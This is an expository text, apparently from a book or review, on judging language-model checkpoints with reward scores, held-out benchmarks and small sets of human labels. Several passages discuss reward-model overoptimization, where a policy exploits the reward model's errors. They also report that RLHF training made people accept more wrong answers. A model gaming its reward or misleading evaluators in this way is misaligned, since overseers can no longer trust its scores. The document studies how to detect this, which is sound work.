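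The same institute continued the practice with its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 43 tasks for guiding development and four held-out benchmarks, which the team did not run on the model before its release. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports doing the same. Before any chat training, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model beat its predecessor by 19.2 points on the average of the coding tasks and by 13.6 on the held-out coding benchmark. In mathematics, the gains were 8.0 and 7.6 points. Most of the progress the team saw during development was therefore real.

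Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 70B scored almost the same on the mathematics tasks that guided Olmo's development, 61.9 and 62.0, but on the held-out mathematics benchmark Olmo scored 29.6 and Llama 40.3. Olmo's developers may have tuned it to the development tasks, or the held-out format may suit Llama better. Also, one of the four held-out benchmarks, a collection of reasoning problems called BBH, had been a development benchmark for Tülu 3, so it was not new to anyone who had worked on both projects.

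### Using a benchmark to stop training

Developers can use a benchmark to decide when to stop training, as well as for the final check. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cloud platforms where many customers share processors. The platform runs a benchmark at intervals during each training run. After two declines in a row, it ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another customer. If the scores were 60, 64, 67, 66 and 63, the platform would stop after the fifth and keep the third checkpoint.

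The study tested this rule on a simulated platform where 60 percent of the runs that used human feedback overoptimized and the rest were healthy. Of the runs the rule stopped, 98.3 percent were overoptimizing. It missed fewer than 1 in 100 overoptimizing runs and mistakenly stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped a run when its training loss levelled off caught only 38.3 percent of the overoptimizing runs and mistakenly stopped 24.7 percent of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same point in both. Stopping every run halfway freed the most computing time but cut short 64.5 percent of the healthy runs.

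These figures don't show that developers need a benchmark, because Zhang and colleagues generated the training curves from formulas and didn't train a language model. In the overoptimizing runs, the benchmark score peaks between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then falls. In the healthy runs it rises to the end, apart from some random noise, so a falling benchmark score indicates overoptimization by construction. The paper calculates the reward score from the training loss instead of using a reward model, so the score rises in every run and couldn't have revealed overoptimization. The study shows how to use a benchmark signal if the reward and the benchmark diverge, but not how often they diverge in real training. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is testing on real training records.

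The simulation is more useful for deciding how often to run the benchmark and how much noise is acceptable. Running the benchmark after every 5 percent of training saved 24 percent of the planned computing time, but running it after every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent. With 5 points of noise on a 100-point scale, 91 percent of the stopped runs were overoptimizing, and the rule stopped 7 percent of the healthy runs. With 12 points of noise, those figures were 81 and 14 percent.

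Real runs often level off before the end. In *AIPO*, every method stopped improving after roughly 100 to 120 steps. On a flat stretch only noise moves the scores, so any three successive scores are equally likely to come in each of six orders, one of which is two declines in a row. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of seeing two declines in a row at least once is 77 percent. Stopping then does little harm, since the policy was no longer improving, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model.

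### Contamination

All of this assumes that the policy hasn't seen the benchmark's questions. Contamination occurs when questions or answers get into the training data, so a model can score well by remembering them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two of Nvidia's open models, points out that searching for exact copies misses paraphrases, translations and other derived versions. The team compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks, using two measures of similarity to find candidates and an LLM judge to check them. It removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09 percent of the total, but these matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6 percent.

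If a model would have answered half of those questions correctly anyway, memorizing all of them would raise its score on the whole set by up to 3 points, which is as large as many of the differences between checkpoints. The Nemotron team notes that contamination can also lead to a worse final model, because developers use the same benchmarks to choose checkpoints and may pick the one that has memorized the most.

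The damage depends on when the leak happened. If the questions were in the training data used before the run, all ten checkpoints start with the same advantage, and much of it cancels when a developer compares them. Leaks in the run's own data are worse, because later checkpoints have been trained on more of the leaked questions. Of the samples the Nemotron team removed, 5,878 came from its reinforcement learning data.

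Thorough searches are hard because the training data are so large. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) analysed all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only 1 percent of its 6 terabytes of pretraining text, so a question that appears once in the pretraining text has a 1 percent chance of being in the sample.

Looking for signs of memorization in the finished model is also unreliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately contaminated a small model and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Before this further training, a detector gave a leaked question a higher suspicion score than a clean one 91 percent of the time. After 280 steps of it, the detector did little better than guessing, while the model's scores continued to rise. The best defence is to write new questions after collecting the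 training data, or to keep the questions private.

### Saturation and noise

Even a clean benchmark can be too hard or too easy to tell checkpoints apart. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. When the benchmark launched in March, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1 percent. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 percent for the company's new model and described the benchmark as saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 percent. Ten checkpoints of a leading model would all have scored near zero in March and might all have scored near 100 in November, so a developer would have learned almost nothing by comparing their scores in either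 month.

Saturation depends on the model, though. A benchmark that is too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra may still be useful to someone training a small model. *Olmo 3* addresses the opposite problem, that small models can score no better than chance on benchmarks that matter later. In experiments with such models, it measures the probability a model gives the correct answer, even when the model would answer wrongly. If that probability rises from 1 to 5 percent, accuracy may stay at zero, but the information needed to specify the answer falls from 6.6 bits to 4.3. Dividing the number of bits by the answer's length in bytes makes long and short answers comparable.

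Small benchmarks are also noisy. Verma found that checkpoints ranked on 36 questions changed order when the test grew to 500. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each has an even chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others. The highest scorer will average about 63 percent on 36 questions and about 53 percent on 500. Picking the highest scorer therefore exaggerates its quality, much more so on a short test.

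Asking each question many times removes only some of the noise in a benchmark score. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested the same trained checkpoint three times on 30 competition problems, with 32 answers per problem each time, and got scores of 44.6, 46.5 and 44.2 percent. The paper therefore treats differences of a point or less on a test of this size as noise. These repeats measure only the random variation in generating answers. Another 30 problems could give quite a different score, though much of that variation cancels out in comparisons between checkpoints that answer the same problems.

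The Olmo 3 team chose its benchmarks partly by how noisy they were. It tested the last 50 checkpoints from training an earlier model, which should differ little in ability, and ten other models trained with similar amounts of compute. A useful benchmark shows small jumps between neighbouring checkpoints and large gaps between the models. The team dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching which answer they favoured. It also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full benchmarks where it could. Judging by reward models has the same problem, since a reward score averaged over 36 prompts would also be noisy.

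### Dependence on the setup

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapted harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapted test cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 percent in November also came from the adapted harness. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

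Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, takes the gap as a reason to doubt the higher score. The title goes too far, since the harness stores the model's reasoning but doesn't solve the games. The lower score measures what the model can do with notes alone, while the higher one measures what it can do when it keeps its earlier reasoning, which is closer to how a customer might use it. But someone who saw 62.7 percent for one model and 100 percent for the next, without knowing about the harness, would greatly overestimate the progress between them, which was 7.6 points on the standard harness.

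A developer comparing checkpoints can avoid this by using the same harness for all of them, but the ranking may still depend on which harness the developer chose. *Tulu 3* tested twelve models on the same mathematics questions with two kinds of prompt. One showed worked examples in a format meant for base models, and the other gave instructions as a user might. A version of Llama 3.1 with older Tülu training came first with the worked examples, at 21.7 percent, narrowly ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B. With the instructions, Qwen scored 54.7 percent, and the Llama version came eighth with 13.6 percent.

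Training can also change how well a policy performs under a given setup, as when the Tülu models began to write LaTeX everywhere. Part of a change in score between two checkpoints may then reflect formatting. Reading a sample of the answers the program marked wrong is a quick way to check.

### Narrow coverage and tuning

The most serious limitation of benchmarks with answer keys is that they can't cover open-ended work such as letters of condolence. One can build a held-out test for such work, but a person or a model must then judge the results.

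In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often human judges found the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Unlike a reward score, this percentage has a plain meaning, because it is the share of paid jobs that an agent did at least as well as a professional. However, judging whole projects takes far too long to repeat every hundred training steps.

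A language model can judge open-ended answers faster than people can. The Tülu 3 team built a benchmark for this called HREF, which covers 11 kinds of task, including brainstorming, summarizing and rewriting. For most of them, Llama 3.1 70B compares two answers, often with a human-written answer as a guide. The full procedure agreed with the majority of human raters 69.4 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (67 percent). But using a model as the judge gives up some of the independence that made benchmarks attractive, because the judge may have the same bias toward long or confident answers as the reward model.

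Benchmarks with answer keys can also take a long time to run. The Olmo 3 team spent 36 hours fine-tuning its larger model at four learning rates and then about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints, partly because reasoning models write such long answers. Reward scoring still requires the policy to generate those answers, and running a reward model takes more computation than comparing a final answer with a key. Reward scores save the most time when short answers are enough or when the alternative is a human judge.

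Narrow tests also encourage developers to tune models to them, as the persona data in *Tulu 3* showed. Gehrmann warns that relying on a few benchmarks could create a monoculture in which those benchmarks determine what everyone optimizes. An unseen suite can expose such tuning but can't correct it. If a team changes its training after a poor result on the suite and tests again, the suite has become a development benchmark. The team then needs another unseen suite, and good benchmarks take time to build.

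### Reweighting benchmarks to match preferences

A benchmark can be independent, clean and precise and still measure something users don't care about. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, try to correct this without writing new questions. Their method gives each question its own weight, where an ordinary benchmark counts them all equally, and chooses the weights so that the weighted total ranks models in the order people prefer.

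Suppose model A answers the first two of three questions correctly and model B only the third, but users prefer B. A wins by 2 to 1 if the questions have equal weights, but B wins by 1.5 to 1 if the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The method finds such weights by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the known preferences, using the weighted totals in place of reward scores. In this example, the difference of 0.5 gives B a 62 percent chance of being preferred. Weights can also be negative, so that a correct answer lowers a model's total.

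Gutierrez and colleagues used public results for 4,576 models, of which 4,364 had complete data, on about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. The method had more weights than models and could easily fit the known preferences by accident, so they tested the weights on new models. In the hardest version, they fitted the weights on models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and then ranked the larger ones. The table shows the percentage of pairs of models that the method put in the right order, where guessing would get 50. The third column uses only the task, out of 52, whose ranking best matched the preferences.

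| Preference to match | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, according to ArmoRM | 54.2 | 67.5 | 77.8 |
| Helpfulness, according to a GPT-2 reward model | 48.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Honesty, according to ArmoRM | 55.9 | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| Honesty, according to a reward model called DPA | 56.7 | 67.9 | 74.6 |

The learned weights beat equal weights in every row, but for the GPT-2 reward model they were no better than picking one suitable task. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the benchmark already has some relation to the preferences.

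It also needs a lot of data, roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Existing techniques for finding the most informative questions can reduce the 5,000 to 1,500 with little loss. A group of as few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found such groups by testing many and picking the best, and had no way to identify them in advance. A developer with ten checkpoints would have to learn the weights from other people's models and hope that they also worked for those checkpoints.

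As the table's first column indicates, the preferences came from reward models, not people. Gutierrez and colleagues had reward models score each model's answers to the IFEval prompts, which they kept out of the reweighting, and treated the resulting ranking as the truth. They acknowledge that reward models may not capture the full variety of human preferences. The low figures for equal weights could therefore mean that benchmarks miss much of what makes a model useful, or that the reward models respond to something else, such as style. The two reward models for helpfulness gave quite different results, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

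This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to check a reward model. If the weights come from the reward model's own preferences, some agreement between the weighted benchmarks and the reward model is built in. The answer keys still offer some protection, since a policy can't solve an algebra problem by sounding helpful, but the choice of which problems count is no longer independent of the reward model. Weights learned from human votes would avoid this, but Gutierrez and colleagues concede that anyone with reliable votes on a thousand models already has a good ranking.

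### Reward scores and benchmarks compared

The table compares the two measures as a developer would use them to choose between checkpoints of one run.

| | Reward scores | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low when the same reward model supplies the training signal | High at first, lower with every leak and every decision based on the results |
| Coverage | Any prompt, but reliable only on prompts and answers like those in the reward model's training data | Only the tasks in the benchmark, and mostly those with a checkable answer |
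| Cost | Generating answers and running the reward model, plus new human comparisons as the policy changes | Generating answers, which can be long, plus very little for a key or a great deal for human judges |
| Meaning of the number | Only differences on the same prompts have a clear meaning | A share of tasks solved, under one particular setup |
| Typical failure | The score rises because the policy exploits the reward model's errors | The score rises because of memorization or tuning, or hardly moves because the tasks are too easy, too hard or beside the point |

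## The case for correcting reward scores with a small set of human labels

The third view is that a developer can combine reward scores with human labels. The reward model scores every answer, people label a small random sample, and the developer uses the gap between scores and labels on that sample to correct the average score. The labels serve as the ground truth, and the reward scores reduce the number of labels needed for an equally precise estimate. The reduction depends on how closely the scores and labels agree, and in practice it has been modest.

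### The basic estimator

Suppose a reward model rates a checkpoint's answers to 10,000 prompts at 0.72 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For another 200 prompts drawn at random from the same source, people rate the checkpoint's answers at 0.61 on average and the reward model rates them at 0.70, so the reward model overrates them by 0.09. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.72 gives a corrected estimate of 0.63.

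Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name and extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator:

estimate = (mean model score on the unlabelled answers) + (mean of human score minus model score on the labelled answers)

The human ratings alone would have given 0.61. The corrected estimate is 0.02 higher because the reward model scored the 200 labelled answers slightly below the other 10,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. Using the reward scores therefore removes some of the sampling error that comes from labelling only 200 answers.

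The estimator is unbiased if the labelled answers are a random sample of the kind of answers the developer wants to judge. The reward model's expected average score is then the same on both sets. The formula adds this average once and subtracts it once, so it cancels and leaves the expected human rating. This is true no matter how poor the reward model is. The arbitrary zero point of its scores doesn't matter either, since adding 5 to every score raises the first term by 5 and lowers the second by 5.

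The guarantee fails if annotators skip the long answers or if the labels come from an earlier checkpoint. It also fails if the developer trained the reward model on the same 200 labels, because the scores will then fit those answers unusually well and the measured gap will be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume that the model making the predictions is independent of the data used to correct it.

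### How many labels the scores save

Suppose the human and model scores are each scaled to have a variance of 1, and let c be the correlation between them. If unlabelled answers are plentiful, the first term of the estimator has almost no random error. Nearly all the error comes from the gap between human and model scores, which has a variance of 2 − 2c per label. A human rating alone has a variance of 1, so the basic estimator is more precise than human ratings alone only if c is above 0.5. If c is 0.4, the variance is 1.2, and the developer would get a more precise estimate without the reward model.

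The remedy is to multiply the model scores by a weight, λ, in both terms. The model's average still cancels, so the estimate stays unbiased. The variance per label becomes 1 − 2λc + λ², which reaches its minimum of 1 − c² when λ = c. At that weight, the estimate is as precise as one from 1/(1 − c²) times as many human labels used alone.

With c = 0.7, the variance is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 and the multiplier is 1/0.51, or about 2, so the developer's 200 labels are worth about 392. With c = 0.4 they are worth 238, and with c = 0.9 about 1,050. The developer can also use fewer labels without losing precision. The reduction, as a share of the labels, is c², or 49 percent when c is 0.7.

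Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured this saving with real reward models. They estimated how often one language model beats another, using human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a smaller set of conversations. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each pair of reward scores into a preference probability, then correlated that probability with the human choice. The table shows the average percentage of human labels saved.

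| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | 12.2 | 11.9 |

A developer who needed 1,000 human votes would still need 878 with ArmoRM, and 752 with the best scorer in the table. For the fine-tuned versions, Zhou and colleagues trained the reward model only on votes about language models other than the one under evaluation. Fine-tuning saved more votes in every case, but the fine-tuned scores were still badly biased when used without human labels.

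The savings are small partly because single votes are noisy. Suppose that on every prompt 70 percent of people prefer one answer and 30 percent the other, and that each language model gives the popular answer half the time. A reward model that predicted these percentages exactly would still have a c² of only 0.16, because it can't predict which person will cast the vote. A low saving therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is bad, but the developer still has to pay for most of the labels.

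### Comparing two checkpoints

To compare two checkpoints, the developer applies the same formula to the differences between their scores. People rate both checkpoints' answers to each prompt, the reward model scores both, and c becomes the correlation between the difference in human ratings and the difference in reward model scores. Subtracting the scores cancels any constant that the reward model adds for a particular prompt.

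Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this correction on six collections of machine translations with human ratings. They repeatedly hid most of the ratings, estimated the difference between two systems from 20 to 200 labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones, and compared the result with the difference in the full data. When they used only GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

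Gao and colleagues also found that both systems should translate the same inputs, because using separate inputs raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11 to 167 percent on average, depending on the collection. They warn against relying on the usual significance test with few labels, because the developer has to estimate λ and the variance from the same small sample. In simulations, the test then produced false positives more often than it should. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance could produce, was more reliable.

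Reward scores tend to save fewer labels in comparing two versions of a system than in judging a single checkpoint. The two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. The true difference on those tasks is zero, but the scorer may still rate the two answers differently, which adds noise. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives a formula for this under simplifying assumptions, chiefly that the scorer is equally accurate on both versions. If r is the correlation between the two versions' successes and e is the correlation between the scorer's errors on them, the benefit from the scores is multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − e). With r = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this is a quarter, so a scorer that doubled the value of each label for one checkpoint would raise it by only 25 percent in a comparison.

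Li checked this on 1,106 recorded attempts at web tasks by four agents, which experts had labelled as successes or failures. With LLM judges and other automatic evaluators, each label could be worth an average of 1.64 labels for measuring one agent and 1.30 for comparing two. On a set of coding tasks, where 80 tasks had labels for both versions, the judge narrowed the confidence interval by only 5 percent, the same as collecting about 10 percent more labels would have. Neighbouring checkpoints are even more alike in what they get right, which would reduce the benefit further, but the scorer's errors on them are probably more alike too, which would offset some of that loss.

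### A limit on the savings

A more accurate reward model would save more labels, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the saving is limited. In their basic setting, each answer is either good or bad, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and people label a random sample. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are good, then c² can't exceed 0.5. Each label is then worth at most two labels without the judge, however many unlabelled answers the judge scores. They also proved that no unbiased method using the same verdicts and labels can do better than the estimator with the best λ.

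An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 percent of the answers correctly, so it makes 100 errors. If the judge flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers, it misses 40, and its other 60 errors must be correct answers that it flagged as wrong. It has then flagged 120 answers, and half of them are correct. This proportion is the same however many wrong answers the judge catches, so half of its flags are always mistaken.

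In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and also flags 100 right ones, so c² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If an equally accurate judge catches only 50 wrong answers, c² is 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25. A judge that approves everything is also correct 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts carry no information, so it saves no labels. When the model and the judge are each right 99 percent of the time, a label is worth at most 1.98.

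Dorner and colleagues computed how much judge scores could at most reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate 2024 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction was less than half in every case except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was less than half even in many cases where the theorem didn't apply because the judge was better than the evaluated model. Reward models give graded scores, which hold more information, but a similar limit applies. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the reduction grew, but it was still less than half for judging the stronger Claude 3.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports a related limit for its own correction method. Corrected judge scores are more precise than human labels alone only for certain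 combinations of the judge's error rates and the model's true score.

The limit of two applies when judging is about as hard as answering, but judging is often easier. Checking a proof can take less skill than finding it, and a developer may have enough data to train a specialized scorer. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. But as a policy improves during training, it makes fewer mistakes, so the limit moves back towards two if the reward model stays the same.

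### Choosing which answers to label

The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) instead label more of the answers that the automatic scorer is likely to get wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each measured gap by the answer's chance of being labeled. If easy answers have a 5 percent chance and hard ones a 50 percent chance, a gap on an easy answer is multiplied by 20 and a gap on a hard one by 2.

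The gain can be large if the developer knows where the judge's errors are. Suppose again that a model and a judge are each right 90 percent of the time, and that all the judge's errors fall on a recognizable fifth of the prompts, where its verdicts are no better than chance. If people label only those prompts, each label is worth about 4.5 labels on randomly chosen prompts, well above the limit of two. If the errors are spread evenly, choosing which answers to label gains nothing.

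The best probability of having a human label an answer is proportional to the square root of the scorer's expected squared error on that answer, capped at 1. Developers seldom know this error in advance, so they have to estimate it from earlier labels or from the scorer's own confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the lack of early labels and poor confidence estimates as practical problems. Dorner and colleagues tried a simpler approach, dividing questions into groups and sampling from each. For leading models, adding the judge's verdicts still rarely made a human label worth more than two labels used alone.

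A developer can use the same theory to decide how many labels to buy. Suppose a human label costs a dollar, a reward score costs a cent, and the average squared gap between the label and the score is a quarter of the variance of the human ratings. If every answer has the same chance of being labeled, the best choice is to label about 6 percent of them. If the squared gap is nearly as large as the variance, the developer should label every answer and drop the reward model.

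Choosing which answers to label matters most for objectives where failures are rare. If one answer in 200 is unsafe, a random sample of 200 has a 37 percent chance of containing no unsafe answers. Llama 2-Chat falsely refuses about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts, so a random sample would need 2,000 labels to include one false refusal on average. A developer tracking helpfulness and safety therefore needs a separate sample and a separate λ for each, and the safety labels should concentrate on prompts likely to cause failures.

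### Forecasting the gain from optimization

Prediction-powered inference measures answers that a checkpoint has already given. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast how much human ratings will rise if a developer starts optimizing for a proxy. Their method, PACE, needs a sample of answers, each rated by at least two people and scored by the proxy.

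The forecast is for an idealized kind of optimization called an exponential tilt. Start with a pool of answers that are all equally likely, multiply each one's probability by exp(t × score), and rescale the results to sum to one. Raising t moves more of the probability to the answers with high scores. For a given KL divergence from the original pool, no other reweighting raises the average proxy score more. If d is that divergence, Choi and colleagues prove that for small d:

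gain in human rating ≈ A√d + Bd

A = √2 × (covariance of human rating and proxy score) / (standard deviation of proxy score)

A is therefore √2 times the correlation between the proxy scores and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. The square root appears because a tilt that raises the average proxy score by a small number of standard deviations, s, has a KL divergence of about s²/2, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

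B measures how the gain departs from this simple pattern as the tilt favours higher scores. It depends on how good the answers with extreme proxy scores are, with an adjustment for lopsided scores. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain begins to level off. Suppose B is −0.3 and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, which makes A 0.71. At d = 0.10, the forecast gain is 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19 points. A negative B doesn't predict that ratings will eventually fall, so PACE can't locate the start of overoptimization.

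Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts by estimating A and B from 30 percent of the rated items in each dataset and predicting the gain on the other 70 percent, over 50 random splits. They mainly checked values of d up to 0.10, which is a mild change, about the same as going from an even split between two answers to 72–28. The table gives the average error at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own rating units. The reliability column is for a forecast that uses the spread of the human and proxy scores but not how well they agree.

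| Proxy and material | Average actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A alone | Error with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater, summaries | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o as judge, summaries | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Human rater, translations | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Human rater, stories | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The forecast with both terms had the smallest error in every row, between 4 and 17 percent of the actual gain, though for stories it was only slightly more accurate than A alone. Other ways of fitting a curve to the same ratings did about as well, so the evidence is stronger for forecasting from repeated ratings than for this particular formula. The rated and predicted items could also share prompts, which makes the test easier than forecasting for new prompts.

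In 183 of the 187 combinations behind the table, one human rater served as the proxy and the other raters supplied the gold rating. Raters who follow the same instructions probably share fewer exploitable quirks than a reward model has. In smaller tests with reward models as proxies for summary quality, adding B also reduced the error, by 27 percent for Skywork. But these tests reweighted existing summaries rather than training a policy.

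Choi and colleagues trained one small policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a policy to favour the better answer in each pair without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They built 968 pairs from the answers that Skywork scored highest and lowest, and measured the gain with a second reward model instead of people. At an average d of about 0.04, the gain was 0.021, half the 0.042 that an ideal tilt would have achieved. In this test on real training, PACE's forecast with A and B missed the actual gain by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain.

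The checked range is also narrow compared with ordinary practice. Keeping the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of about 0.19 when scores don't tie, almost twice the limit. The best-of-four selection that Meta used with its heart score gives about 0.64. PACE is more useful before training, when a developer can take a very small A as a warning that the proxy isn't worth optimizing.

### Keeping the correction current

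A correction is valid for the checkpoint whose answers people labelled, but may not hold for later ones. Suppose a developer finds at step 500 that the reward model overrates answers by 0.09, and subtracts 0.09 from the score of every later checkpoint. The differences between those checkpoints don't change, so the labels don't improve the comparison. To learn whether the overrating has grown, the developer has to label answers from each checkpoint. At 200 labels per checkpoint, ten checkpoints need 2,000 labels per objective.

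Li shows how much the gap can change between versions of a system. He collected 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, all built on the same simple coding agent but mostly with different language models. Three LLM judges predicted whether each proposed fix would pass the tests. On the same problems, they accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half, apparently because a better agent's wrong answers look more convincing.

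Reusing a correction measured on an old version of a model can be worse than using none. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of the old version's good fixes and 60 percent of its bad ones. A standard method for yes-or-no verdicts recovers the true success rate by subtracting 0.60 from the judged rate and dividing by 0.30, the difference between the two acceptance rates. Now suppose the old and new versions both have a true success rate of 50 percent, but the judge accepts 66 percent of the new version's bad fixes. The judged rates are 75 and 78 percent, a false gain of 3 points. Correcting the new version's rate with the old acceptance rates gives (0.78 − 0.60)/0.30, or 60 percent, which increases the false gain to 10 points.

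Li found that reusing the old version's error rates in this way raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5 across 20 pairs of successive versions. Fresh labels avoided the problem. In the study of web agents, with 80 labelled tasks for each comparison, prediction-powered 95 percent intervals contained the reference difference 94 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for intervals based on the judges alone.

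These agents had not been trained to satisfy the judges, and the versions differed more than neighbouring checkpoints do. When a policy trains on the reward score itself, the gap may change faster relative to the real improvement. Choi and colleagues also call for recalibrating whenever the proxy or the human target changes. When only the prompts or answers have shifted, they suggest checking the old forecast against a small set of new ratings.

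### When people mislabel answers

Prediction-powered inference corrects the reward model's estimate towards the labellers' judgements. If the labellers' mistakes are random and cancel out, the estimate stays unbiased, but the extra noise lowers c, so the method saves fewer labels. Systematic mistakes are worse because they bias the estimate. Suppose 70 percent of a checkpoint's answers are right, and labellers accept all of those and a fifth of the wrong ones. The estimate will settle at 76 percent, and more labels will only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong value.

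Such mistakes are likely when answers are hard to judge. Li reports that two experts who separately labelled 84 of the agents' attempts at web tasks agreed on 89.3 percent of them. Labelling errors can also become more common during training. Li cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. In the example, if a later checkpoint is still right 70 percent of the time but labellers now accept two-fifths of its wrong answers, the estimate rises from 76 to 82 percent.

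A developer can ask experts to spend more time rechecking some of the labels, or run tests where the task allows it. The estimator then works the same way, with the ordinary labels as the score to be corrected and the expert judgements as ground truth. It can't correct errors that the experts also make.

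## Does a rising reward score mean a better model?

The three views differ most over what happens when training itself pushes the reward score up. The usual reason for doubt is Goodhart's law, the warning against turning a measure into a target, which goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law leaves open whether the score will exaggerate progress or rise while quality falls. A developer choosing among ten checkpoints can tolerate exaggeration, because the best checkpoint still tends to get the highest score, but would release the wrong checkpoint if the score rose as quality fell.

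### How random error exaggerates progress

Suppose the proxy reward of an answer is its gold reward plus noise that has nothing to do with quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what a developer gains by selecting answers with a high proxy reward. If gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises in a straight line with the proxy reward. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the noise is independent of the gold reward, the covariance is simply the variance of the gold reward, and the variance of the proxy is the sum of the two variances. Therefore:

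expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Equal variances give a factor of one half, which is why 2 points of reward brought only 1 point of quality in the earlier example. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, the factor is 0.8, and if it has three times the variance, the factor is 0.25. The proxy overstates the gain, but because the factor is never negative, more proxy reward still means more gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds even if the noise isn't normal, as long as it stays within a narrow range. This is an example of regression to the mean. The student with the top mark in an exam is usually both good and lucky, and will probably do a little worse next time.

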